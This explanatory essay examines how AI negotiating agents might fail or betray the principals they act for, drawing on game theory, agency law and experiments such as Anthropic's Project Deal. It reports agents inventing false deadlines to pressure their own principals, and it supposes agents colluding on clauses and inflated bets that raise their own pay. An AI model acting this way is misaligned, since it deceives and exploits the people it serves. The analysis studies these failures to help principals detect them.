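A false deadline leaves the principal no time to check an alternative that is still available. One agent in Pan and colleagues' experiment told its principal that it would finalise the deal unless the principal objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. Agents put unfounded pressure like this on their own principals in 2.5% of negotiations. In Liu's tests, the AI agents' rate of breaches barely changed when the other side invented deadlines for its offers. A principal is in a weaker position than those agents were, because its own agent may be its only source of information about the deadline.

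### Why passing is not enough

Deals C and D both pass this test. But C contains a clause that serves only the agents, and the buyer's agent may have accepted D in return for a job.

The test is weakest for principals who have poor alternatives. If the buyer's best alternative were worth only 10, all five deals would pass, including E. A selfish agent therefore has the most freedom when his principal most needs the deal.

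More capable AI agents will probably pass this test more often without necessarily being more loyal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that, in simulated supply-chain negotiations, more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. A capable agent that wanted the clause in C would also know not to take so much that its principal would prefer to walk away.

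### Three baselines

A principal can compare a deal with walking away, with the deal two loyal agents would have made by default, or with the best deal available. Suppose loyal but cautious agents would have split every issue evenly, as in deal A, and that the even-handed deal B is the best available. Each cell gives the buyer's difference first and then the supplier's.

| Deal | Compared with no deal | Compared with the loyal agents' default (A) | Compared with the best available (B) |
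|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10, +10 | 0, 0 | −15, −15 |
| C | +8, +8 | −2, −2 | −17, −17 |
| D | +2, +48 | −8, +38 | −23, +23 |
| E | −8, +40 | −18, +30 | −33, +15 |

Even A, which loyal agents made, looks bad compared with B. There is also no single best deal, because D has the same total as B and the supplier prefers D. The loyal agents' default is the fairest standard for judging what agents did, because C falls short of it by exactly what the clause cost.

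But nobody can observe a deal that two other agents would have made. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give three reasons why parties may fail to agree on a default. It may be unclear what would have happened, the parties may sincerely expect different things, or each may claim to expect whatever favors it. In the equipment case, the buyer might say loyal agents would have agreed on B at a price 20 lower, which would give it 85. The supplier might say the price would have been 20 higher, which would give it 75. No deal could satisfy both claims, because no deal in the case is worth more than 120 to the two of them together.

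### Improving on a default that nobody can predict

Game theorists have found changes to how agents negotiate, called safe Pareto improvements, that leave every principal at least as well off as the default would have, whatever the default is.

The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In its example, two countries want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give way, and whether to send an army. Sending an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both commissions do it by default. If both also demand the desert, there is a war.

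The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send no army, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choices with the same assigned payoffs, so they should choose as they would have before. The countries' actual payoffs are never lower than under the original instructions.

| What the commissions decide | Payoffs by default, with armies | Actual payoffs under the new instructions |
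|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's notation, Π(*G*) is the outcome the representatives reach when they play game *G*. A new game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if it is certain that *u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) for every player. Because this holds with certainty, neither parliament has to estimate how likely war was. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to anyone with a stake in a game who can choose between versions of it, such as a friend of the players.

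The buyer and the supplier could use the same trick, though this application is not from the literature. Suppose they know that early delivery and a long contract are worth 15 more to each of them than an even split on those issues, but don't know what price their agents would agree on. With an even split, a deal is worth 50 − *t* to the buyer and 40 + *t* to the supplier, where *t* depends on the price. The principals tell their agents to negotiate the price as if the even split applied, then sign at that price with early delivery and a long contract. The deal is now worth 65 − *t* to the buyer and 55 + *t* to the supplier, so each gains 15 whatever *t* is. If the agents can't agree on a price, both principals are left with their best alternatives, as they would have been without the trick.

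The improvement is safe only if the agents bargain as if nothing had changed. Under the even split, the buyer would refuse any *t* above 10. With the better terms, it would accept anything up to 25, and the supplier's agent could exploit this by demanding a higher *t*. A buyer that would have had 50 by default might then end up with 45.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to talks that break down. Two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step, which they call renegotiation, to each program:

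1. Work out what both programs would do by default.
2. If both specify the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
3. Otherwise, stay with the default.

If both programs replace any clash with the third slot, each principal gets 1 instead of 0, the same as they would get by giving in completely to the other's favourite. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what each side believes, being willing to settle for at least this much never looks worse to either side. But this safe improvement on the default can still miss a better deal, since the first slot would be better than the third for one principal and just as good for the other.

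Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements are easier to construct if the players can pay each other. In one of their examples, the players might end up with payoffs of (−9, −9), (5, 1), (1, 5) or (3, 3). With payments and a joint commitment to act on the result, the players can switch to a substitute game in which every payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. Then −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 is unchanged. No payoff falls, and the rescaling doesn't change which outcomes each player prefers, so they should play as they would have in the original game. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size, payments substantially raised the share of games in which a safe improvement existed.

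### What these improvements assume about the agents

The agents must follow their instructions, and each principal must be able to see the other's instructions and make its own depend on them. Otherwise, a country could gain 5 by sending an army against an unarmed neighbour, leaving the neighbour with −5. The agents must also play two games with the same structure in the same way, which is plausible for a program but harder to guarantee for people. An agent who knows that better terms will replace the even split may find it hard to bargain as if the even split will stand.

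The improvement can also change the default it is supposed to improve on. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. An assistant that knows a clash will end in the third slot has less reason to give up the first. The other side might therefore agree to the improvement only if the assistant makes the same demands it would have made had the other side refused. To check this, each side has to know what the other would have done. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the programs can read each other's code, but human negotiators have no equivalent ability.

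If there are several safe improvements, the principals have to agree on one. The buyer and the supplier could share the extra 30 equally, or adjust the price so that the buyer gets 25 and the supplier 5. Both are safe, but the buyer prefers the second and the supplier the first, so they have a new bargaining problem. If they can't agree, they go back to the default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this problem harder, because money can also move gains from one player to another.

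Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that each principal trusts its representative's judgment, but a principal who suspects collusion doubts that judgment. If an agent wants a clause because it prolongs his engagement, instructions about how to value the outcomes won't remove that incentive. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the parliaments could pay their commissions according to the payoffs in the instructions. That would help only if the agents' other rewards, such as the 2 that each gets from the clause, were too small to matter.

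## Judging the deal by what each principal would want if fully informed

After comparing a deal with walking away, each principal can also ask whether she would still choose it if she knew what else she could have had and what her agent gained from it. Even if both principals are happy with the deal, their agents may not have done their job. People are often content with a deal because they don't know these things.

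### Why a principal's approval is weak evidence

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the report on the December 2025 market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, shows how much a satisfied principal can miss. Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then traded with $100 each and could not consult the participants.

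Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of being Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants did not know about the difference. One of the all-Opus runs was real. It produced 186 deals, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

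Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. On average, for the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the averages may overstate the advantage, since the agents decided which sales took place.

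The participants then saw their results from all four runs and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

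A sample of 28 is too small to rule out a real difference in these ratings, and because both ends of the scale mean "unfair", opposite complaints can average out to 4. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic's staff, who may not have cared about two or three dollars. Still, they did not rate the weaker agents' deals as less fair, even though they could compare four sets of results. A principal who sees a single contract is even less likely to notice a loss of this size.

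One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but it didn't know he already had the snowboard, which would have stopped the purchase, and it had no way to ask him. Being fully informed therefore means combining what the principal knows with what the agent knows. The purchase also fell within the participant's mandate to buy things he would like, which shows that giving an agent a mandate doesn't mean approving the deal that follows.

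### What a fully informed principal would know

The supplier in the equipment case might approve deal C because of any of four gaps in what it knows.

| What the principal needs to know | How a gap could lead the supplier to approve deal C |
|---|---|
| The terms | Nobody at the supplier has read the clause that prolongs the agents' engagements |
| Their effects | The managers have read it but don't realise that it will cost them 2 |
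| The agent's interests and contacts | They don't know that their agent gains 2 from it, or that she settled it privately with the buyer's agent |
| The alternatives | They think the buyer insisted on it, although the same contract was available without it |

The agent's interests differ from the other items on the list because the clause costs the supplier 2 whoever gains from it. A supplier that knew the terms, the effects and the alternatives could reject the clause without learning anything about its agent. But real principals get much of that information from the agent, who may misreport it, and if they know what the agent stands to gain, they know which parts to check.

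As with a risky alternative, the deal should be judged by how things looked at the time of signing. A "fully informed" principal therefore knows everything that somebody could have found out by then and has unbiased odds for the rest, including the future. The standard doesn't require the agent to have collected every fact, since spending $5,000 to learn something that would improve the deal by $500 would serve the principal poorly.

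### Preferring a deal and holding out for more

A fully informed principal would seem to know the other side's reservation value too, but then no deal could satisfy both principals. In deal B the buyer gets 65 and the supplier 55. If the buyer had known that the supplier's best alternative was worth only 30, it could have demanded a price 24 lower, leaving itself with 89 and the supplier with 31. If the supplier had known that the buyer's best alternative was worth 40, it could have demanded a price 24 higher, leaving itself with 79 and the buyer with 41. Both would therefore have held out for more, and the same is true at almost any price.

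The test is whether an informed principal would prefer the deal to each alternative they could have had without the other side accepting less. These alternatives include walking away, a rival's offer, and the same contract without a term that the other side never wanted. The same contract at a better price doesn't count because the other side would have to pay for it, so the test doesn't ask whether the principal would have held out for more.

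Deal B passes this test. The supplier would prefer D, but D would leave the buyer 23 worse off. Deal C fails because both principals would rather have deal A. The folding bike sale also passes if the owner was glad to be rid of the bike for $38. He lost $27 to the buyer because he had the weaker bargainer.

Knowing the other side's limit mostly changes what a principal can demand, while knowing more about the goods changes what they are worth to her. But the limit can also be evidence about the goods. If the owner of a used oven would accept a tenth of the usual price, the oven may be faulty. In that case, the buyer needs to know about the fault, and the low limit matters only as a hint of it.

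Knowing about the agent can also add an alternative. Suppose the buyer is about to sign deal D when it learns that the supplier has promised its agent a job. The buyer would still rather have 42 than 40. But it can now consider sending someone else to reopen the talks. If it thinks that a new agent would have an even chance of getting deal B and otherwise come back with nothing, reopening is worth

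0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 40 = 52.5

Deal D no longer looks good, although the buyer has learned nothing about the supplier's limit.

### Philosophical accounts of informed preference

Economists often treat what people prefer as what is good for them. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even if stopping would be better for him on the whole. Several philosophers and economists have tried to solve this problem by correcting the preferences.

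John Harsanyi's *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) distinguishes people's manifest preferences from their true preferences, the ones they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) sets a more demanding standard. A desire is rational if it would survive what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. A smoker who knows the statistics but never dwells on them has not yet tested his desire in this way.

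Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) refines this test by treating the fully informed person as an adviser to his actual self, rather than as someone choosing on his own behalf. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A second Lonnie, with full knowledge of the first one's body and circumstances, would want him to want clear liquids.

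Judging a contract only by what an all-knowing buyer would choose for itself would rule out every clause that protects people against what they don't know. Suppose a used machine is in perfect order, and the buyer can pay 1 for the right to have it inspected. A buyer who knew the machine was sound would not pay for that right, but an adviser could still recommend it to the real buyer, who can't be sure.

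David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could have all the information that full-information theories call for. To compare two ways of life, a person would have to know what it is like to live each one. But part of what it is like to live as an Amish person may be not knowing what other lives offer, and someone who already knew could not have that experience. Trying the lives one after another doesn't help, because each would affect how the person experienced the next.

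Connie Rosati raises a further problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To appreciate every life open to her, a person would need capacities and traits she lacks, some of which may be incompatible with one another. Her fully informed version might be so different from her that it is unclear why that version's wishes should count for more than a stranger's.

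Both objections are powerful against a theory of what makes a whole life go well, but much weaker against a test of one contract. The equipment buyer is choosing among a handful of deals that differ in price, date and duration, and a page of facts would be enough to compare them. Reading that page would not turn the buyer's managers into different people. The objections are more serious when a deal changes the people who make it, as a merger, a move abroad or a divorce settlement can. A principal may then have no settled preference for her agent to discover, however many facts she learns.

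A test for agents should leave out Brandt's demand for vividness. If a principal knows the facts and still wants a contract that others think is bad for her, a loyal agent can argue with her but should respect her choice. An agent who could dismiss her wishes because she hadn't thought about the facts vividly enough would have an excuse for ignoring any instruction.

### What agency law requires for consent

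The law has a working version of this test. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) come from a summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, which courts often follow. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, but under section 8.06 the principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach this duty. Her consent counts only if

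- the agent acts in good faith and deals fairly with her in getting it
- the agent discloses every fact that he knows, or should know, would reasonably affect her judgment, unless she already knows it or has shown that she doesn't want to
- she consents to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

Under this rule, the buyer's signature on deal C does not excuse its agent. The agent would have to point out the clause, say that he gains 2 from it, and add that the same contract was available without it. If he didn't know this but should have, he is still at fault.

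*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015), by the Restatement's chief drafter, explains why the law requires more for consent to disloyalty than for a mandate. A principal who gives an agent authority expresses her will in advance, and that authority can bind her to a contract she no longer wants when he signs it. She and the agent can also agree on the scope of his job without telling each other everything. But a principal is vulnerable to disloyalty and normally expects loyalty, so general permission to be disloyal is not enough. DeMott compares consent to disloyalty with a victim's consent to an intentional wrong, which is effective only if the victim was actually willing for that act to happen.

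Approval after the event must also be informed. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, holds a principal liable for acts she approved afterwards only if she consciously decided to approve them with full knowledge of all relevant events.

The legal rule and the test of informed preference can give different answers, because the rule depends on how the agent treated the principal and the test depends on whether the deal suits the principal. Suppose the agents stopped at deal A because even careful agents would not have found deal B. Neither has breached a duty, but fully informed principals would prefer B. Or suppose the buyer tells its agent that it doesn't want to hear about his other engagements. Its consent to deal C can then be valid even if it would have refused the deal had it known about them.

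The legal duty also applies only to agents in the legal sense. DeMott describes a lawsuit against Priceline, a travel website that invited customers to name a price for a hotel room. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and kept the difference on top of its stated fee. Customers who had not known this claimed that Priceline was their agent and had secretly profited at their expense. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim in 2013 because it did not consider Priceline their agent.

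An informed customer might still object, because the hotel would have received the same amount if the customer had paid less. The intermediary kept the difference between what the customer paid and what the hotel received, much as the agents gained from the clause in deal C. A company whose AI system shops for people could use the same legal defence.

### Gains that exist only because the principals disagree

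Sometimes both principals know all the terms and both expect to gain, yet the deal creates nothing. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that a stock index will rise over the next year, and the supplier thinks there is a 30% chance. The index has nothing to do with either business. Their agents add a clause to deal B that lowers the price by 10 if the index rises and raises it by 10 if the index falls. Each principal has in effect staked 10, and each expects to gain

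0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

The deal now seems to be worth 69 to the buyer and 59 to the supplier, a total of 128, although no terms could be worth more than 120 in total before. The extra 8 disappears when both values are calculated with the same probability. If that probability is *p*, the buyer gains 20*p* − 10 and the supplier gains 10 − 20*p*, which add up to zero.

| Probability that the index rises | Buyer | Supplier | Total |
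|---|---|---|---|
| Each principal's own estimate | 69 | 59 | 128 |
| 70% | 69 | 51 | 120 |
| 50% | 65 | 55 | 120 |
| 30% | 61 | 59 | 120 |

Mongin calls agreement of this sort spurious unanimity, meaning that people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some of the poor country's people expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods that will end the old way of life, and they welcome this. The others expect only a little extra trade, which will make life easier and leave their traditions intact. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this as a reason to build it. One group must be wrong about what will happen, and if everyone knew which, some people would no longer want the bridge.

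Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make people's lives more convenient. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the reverse. Mongin considers their agreement spurious. By that standard, nearly every trade on different priorities would be spurious, including deal B, in which the buyer wants early delivery and puts up with the long contract, while the supplier does the reverse.

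That goes too far for negotiations. Mongin has in mind an observer who must decide what is good for a whole society and needs reasons of his own for the decision. Negotiating agents only have to serve their principals. The buyer and the supplier can both be right about what early delivery is worth to them, but at least one of them is wrong about the index.

### Telling a bet from a real joint gain

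In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) distinguish trades based on different tastes from trades based on different beliefs. In one of their examples, Alice values an apple as much as two bananas and Bob values a banana as much as two apples, so she trades her banana for his apple. In another, Ann thinks the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is two thirds, Bill thinks it is one third, and they bet a dollar on it. The two exchanges are mathematically identical, but a bystander has no reason to talk Alice out of the trade, whereas one of the two beliefs about oil must be mistaken.

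Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to the usual Pareto comparison. A deal *f* No-Betting-Pareto dominates a deal *g* if everyone whom the switch affects prefers *f* by their own beliefs, and if there is also some single probability *p*₀ under which they would all prefer it:

Σ *p*₀(*s*) *uᵢ*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*₀(*s*) *uᵢ*(*g*(*s*)) for every person *i*

Here *s* runs over the possible events, and *uᵢ*(*f*(*s*)) is what deal *f* is worth to person *i* if event *s* happens. The belief *p*₀ has to exist, but nobody has to hold it.

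A pure bet, which only moves money between the parties, cannot meet the condition if their starting positions don't depend on the outcome and nobody enjoys risk for its own sake. One shared probability could make the bet attractive to all of them only if each won money on average. But their winnings add up to zero in every event, so their average winnings also add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

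Insurance passes the test of what each principal would want if fully informed. The small ovenmaker gave the supermarket chain a price cut for taking on the risk of higher steel prices. Both sides gained, and both put the chance of a rise at 50%. Even if the maker had put the chance at 60% and the chain at 40%, the contract would pass, because both would still have wanted it at 50%.

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of Agnes, who needs $1 million for a company that would net $10 million if it succeeded. She thinks it has a 90% chance but can't bear to risk her own money. Barry, a venture capitalist, thinks the chance is 30% and puts up the million for half the profit. By his own estimate he gains

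0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8

or $800,000. He would gain at any probability above one sixth, so the disagreement does not drive the deal.

A price that depends on future events is not a bad sign in itself. It can even make disagreement harmless, for example when a seller thinks its company's new product has an 80% chance of success and a buyer thinks 40%.

| | Product succeeds | Product fails |
|---|---|---|
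| Value of the company to the buyer | 100 | 40 |
| Value to the seller if it keeps the company | 90 | 30 |
| Price | 95 | 35 |

The buyer runs the company better, so the company is worth 10 more in the buyer's hands whether or not the product succeeds. But because they disagree about the odds of success, the seller values keeping the company at 78 and the buyer values getting it at 64, so no fixed price would suit them both. With the price in the last row, each gains 5 whatever happens, and neither has to persuade the other about the odds. Linking the price to the product's success removes the bet on the product that a fixed price would involve, whereas linking the price of equipment to a stock index adds a bet.

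A principal can use the condition without knowing what the other side believes. The principal needs only to know roughly how each side values money in each event, and then look for a probability under which both would gain. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that regulators could apply it to large financial trades by asking the parties to name one shared belief under which none of them loses.

But the condition is lenient enough that agents could abuse it. Suppose the bet on the index also gives each side 1 from an outside sponsor if the index ends the year exactly where it began. Both principals gain under a belief that the index will probably end unchanged and is otherwise equally likely to rise or fall. The clause would pass, although nobody holds that belief and the original bet remains. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on which events the analyst includes. A stricter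 rule by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong uses only the parties' own beliefs and mixtures of them, which would exclude the sponsored clause. Gilboa and colleagues prefer the looser version because, once the parties disagree, they may all be wrong. Gilboa and Samuelson later argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that even the looser version may exclude too much when people don't reason from precise probabilities.

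### When principals agree and are both wrong

A deal can meet the shared-belief condition and still not suit the principals, if they would change their minds after pooling what they know. In Mongin's example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, privately look at it and put it back. They then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (none or two) or odd (one). Suppose 5% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each is 95% sure that the other drew a black ball, and so that the number is odd, but it is two.

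If these two were principals, they would hold the same belief and both approve an investment that paid off only if the number was odd. Two agents who compared notes would see at once that the investment was worthless. Mongin points out that the two people could also correct the mistake by telling each other their estimates, because each would then realise that the other must have drawn white.

Openness between agents can protect both principals. A buyer may know that one of its plants is about to close, and a supplier may know that a subsidy is about to end. A joint project might look attractive given either fact alone but not given both. If the agents learned both facts and said nothing to their principals because they earn a fee when the project goes ahead, the principals would approve a deal that neither would want if fully informed.

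### When a contract follows each side's beliefs

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, take a friendlier view of bets. They ask how one agent, such as a robot with two owners, should act for principals with different beliefs. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

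0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Critch and Russell prove that any policy that is Pareto-efficient by the principals' own beliefs must favour whoever predicted better. The agent starts with a weight for each principal and multiplies it by the probability that this principal gave to what the agent then observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a probability of 0.9 to the cake being red while Bob gave 0.1. If the cake turns out red, their weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 (0.9 × her utility of 30), cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so the agent gives it all to Alice.

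They infer that a contract between principals with different beliefs will tend to settle bets between them, even if nobody describes it that way. They think making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, including those between countries that might otherwise race to build powerful AI systems.

The cake policy looks worse under a shared probability. If the chance of red is *q*, Alice expects 30*q* and Bob 30(1 − *q*), so together they expect 30. Sharing the cake would give them 40 in total, because the second half is worth less to either of them than the first half is to the other. Whenever *q* is between one third and two thirds, both would do better with half each, even though the policy looked better to both by their own beliefs.

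Critch and Russell assume that the principals already know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising their own in response. If Alice knows that Bob is 90% sure of green, and why, and she still wants the bet, her preference is about as well informed as it can be. But if her agent never told her that Bob disagreed, she may have mistaken a large gamble for a free gain.

Similar problems arise when combining several principals' preferences into one. Economists have proved that no method can meet certain reasonable conditions all at once. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces the earlier theorems of this kind to spurious unanimity, in which people agree on a choice only because their disagreements about tastes and beliefs cancel out. The paper's own first theorem, which has a different source, shows that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with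 respect for people's tastes even when they all share the same set of possible beliefs.

### Whether agents who arrange such bets serve their principals

There is a case for letting agents make bets that match their principals' beliefs. If the buyer believes that the index will probably rise, its agent has found someone willing to bet against it on even terms. An agent who refused because of his own opinion about the index would be substituting his judgment for his principal's, and the principal may bet its own money as it likes.

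But neither agent can tell their principal that the clause is a joint gain, like early delivery in exchange for a long contract, because it helps one principal only by hurting the other. It also adds risk that neither business had before, which matters to a principal who dislikes risk.

The agents may have their own reasons to like the clause. Suppose each earns 5% of what the deal seems to be worth to his or her principal. The clause seems to add 4 for each principal, so each agent earns an extra 0.2. If the agents raise the stakes from 10 to 100, the apparent gain for each principal rises to 40 and each agent's extra pay rises to 2, as much as from the clause in deal C. They can keep increasing their pay this way without creating any value.

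Whether this is collusion against the principals depends on whose probabilities count. By the principals' own estimates, no other deal would have been better for both, so the deal doesn't meet the definition. But if the true chance of a rise is 50%, the bet is worth nothing to either principal, each pays 2 in commission for it, and both would have been better off with plain deal B. At 60%, the buyer gains 18 after commission and the supplier loses 22, so the clause harms only the supplier.

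One way to resolve this is to ask what the agents believed. If both thought the index was as likely to rise as to fall, they knew they were charging their principals for nothing. That estimate would reasonably affect each principal's judgment, so under the American Law Institute's rule the agents should have disclosed it, along with the commission. A loyal agent would also tell his principal that the other side is betting the opposite way, and give the other side's reasons if they are not confidential. If the principal still wants the bet, it has made an informed choice.

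Gilboa and colleagues are stricter with institutions that manage other people's money. They can imagine someone defending an individual's right to trade on unusual beliefs, but not a pension fund that makes such trades for its members. An agent authorized to buy equipment is in a similar position. The buyer asked for machines at a good price and would not ordinarily expect the purchase to include a stake in the stock market, so the agent needs the buyer's specific consent.

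AI agents may find it harder than people to claim an honest difference of opinion. Two agents running on the same model with the same information would probably give nearly the same odds for the index. If so, at least one of them would be recommending a clause that it estimates doesn't benefit its principal.

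## Deals that leave both principals worse off than another deal would

A principal can compare a deal with her best alternative, or with what she would choose if fully informed, by looking only at her own side. Checking whether another deal would have been better for both principals requires looking at both sides together. Agents who collude against their principals always pass up such a deal, so this check comes closer to detecting collusion than the other two comparisons. But loyal agents also fail to reach such deals, and in some experiments AI agents fail most of the time.

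### The shared shortfall

The shared shortfall of a deal is the largest gain that both principals could have had at once by switching to another available deal. To calculate it, take each of the other deals in turn, work out what each principal would gain by switching, and write down the smaller of the two gains. The largest number on the list is the shared shortfall. If no number is above zero, the shared shortfall is zero. In symbols,

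*S*(*x*) = max(0, max over *y* of min(*v*₁(*y*) − *v*₁(*x*), *v*₂(*y*) − *v*₂(*x*)))

Here *x* is the signed deal, *y* runs over the other available deals, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values to the two principals. The measure is not standard, but it follows from the definition of collusion against principals, which requires that both principals would have preferred another available deal.

Suppose the agents in the equipment case signed deal C. Switching to A would leave each principal 2 better off, and switching to B would leave each 17 better off. D would leave the supplier 40 better off but the buyer 6 worse off, and E would leave the buyer 16 worse off. The shared shortfall of C is therefore 17.

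| Signed deal | Buyer | Supplier | Best switch for both | Gains from switching | Shared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | B | 15, 15 | 15 |
| B | 65 | 55 | None | | 0 |
| C | 48 | 38 | B | 17, 17 | 17 |
| D | 42 | 78 | None | | 0 |
| E | 32 | 70 | D | 10, 8 | 8 |

These figures count only the five deals in the table. If the agents could set any price, they could have signed deal B with the price moved 24 in the supplier's favour, which is worth 41 to the buyer and 79 to the supplier. Both would gain 9 by switching from E to this deal. When the price can move freely and a dollar is worth the same to both sides, the shared shortfall is half the difference between the deal's total and the best possible total, which here is (120 − 102)/2 = 9.

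Deal D has no shared shortfall because it is as efficient as deal B, so the measure would miss a buyer's agent who accepted D in return for a job.

Deal C has the largest shortfall in the table, but 15 of the 17 comes from the agents' failure to find deal B, and only 2 from the clause that prolongs their engagements. More skilful agents could have added the same clause to deal B, leaving the principals with 63 and 53 and a shared shortfall of 2, all of it due to collusion. A firm that investigated deals in order of shortfall would question a loyal pair who stopped at deal A before it questioned this colluding pair.

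Taking the smaller of two gains also assumes that both are in the same unit. If the supplier's accounts used points worth $2,000 each, its gain from switching from C to B would be recorded as 8.5, and the shared shortfall would appear to fall by half. Whether the shortfall is above zero doesn't depend on the units, because it depends only on which deal each principal prefers. A shortfall of zero is a slightly weaker condition than Pareto efficiency. A switch that gave the buyer 10 and the supplier nothing would be a Pareto improvement, but the smaller gain would be zero.

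### Why loyal agents miss joint gains

An agent who hides what a deal is worth to his principal usually gets a better price, but if both agents do this, they can miss a deal that both principals wanted. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure avoids this problem in general.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one object. Each side knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are unrelated, and neither side can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. Ideally, a sale would happen whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They showed that no procedure can achieve this if each side can refuse to take part, each acts in its own interest, and no outsider contributes money. The result covers haggling, sealed bids and mediation.

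A small example shows why. It is separate from the theorem, which assumes that values vary continuously, as Ohio State University's lecture notes explain. Suppose the bakery is selling a used mixer that is worth either $0 or $80 to the owner and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely.

| Worth to the owner | Worth to the buyer | Gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|
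| $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $0 | $100 | $100 |
| $80 | $100 | $20 |
| $80 | $20 | None |

If every worthwhile sale goes through, the average gain is $35. But a buyer who values the mixer at $100 can claim to value it at $20 and still get it half the time, when it is worth nothing to the owner. He would pay at most $20 per purchase on average, because buyers who really value it at $20 would refuse to take part if they had to pay more. Pretending would earn him at least 0.5 × $80 = $40 on average, so he will be honest only if honesty earns him at least that much.

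By the same reasoning, an owner to whom the mixer is worth nothing can claim that it is worth $80, so she will be honest only if she earns at least $40. Buyers who value the mixer at $100 and owners who value it at $0 each appear half the time, so keeping both honest requires giving the two sides an average of at least $20 + $20 = $40 per negotiation. Sales create an average of only $35, so someone would have to add at least $5 per negotiation or some worthwhile sales would have to fail.

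*Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, considers a case in which each side's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. Suppose the range is $0 to $100, and each side secretly writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the owner's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found in 1983 that this game has an equilibrium in which the buyer writes two thirds of his value plus $8.33 and the owner writes two thirds of hers plus $25. A buyer who values the mixer at $60 then offers $48.33 and an owner who values it at $40 asks for $51.67, so they miss a sale that would have left them $20 better off in total.

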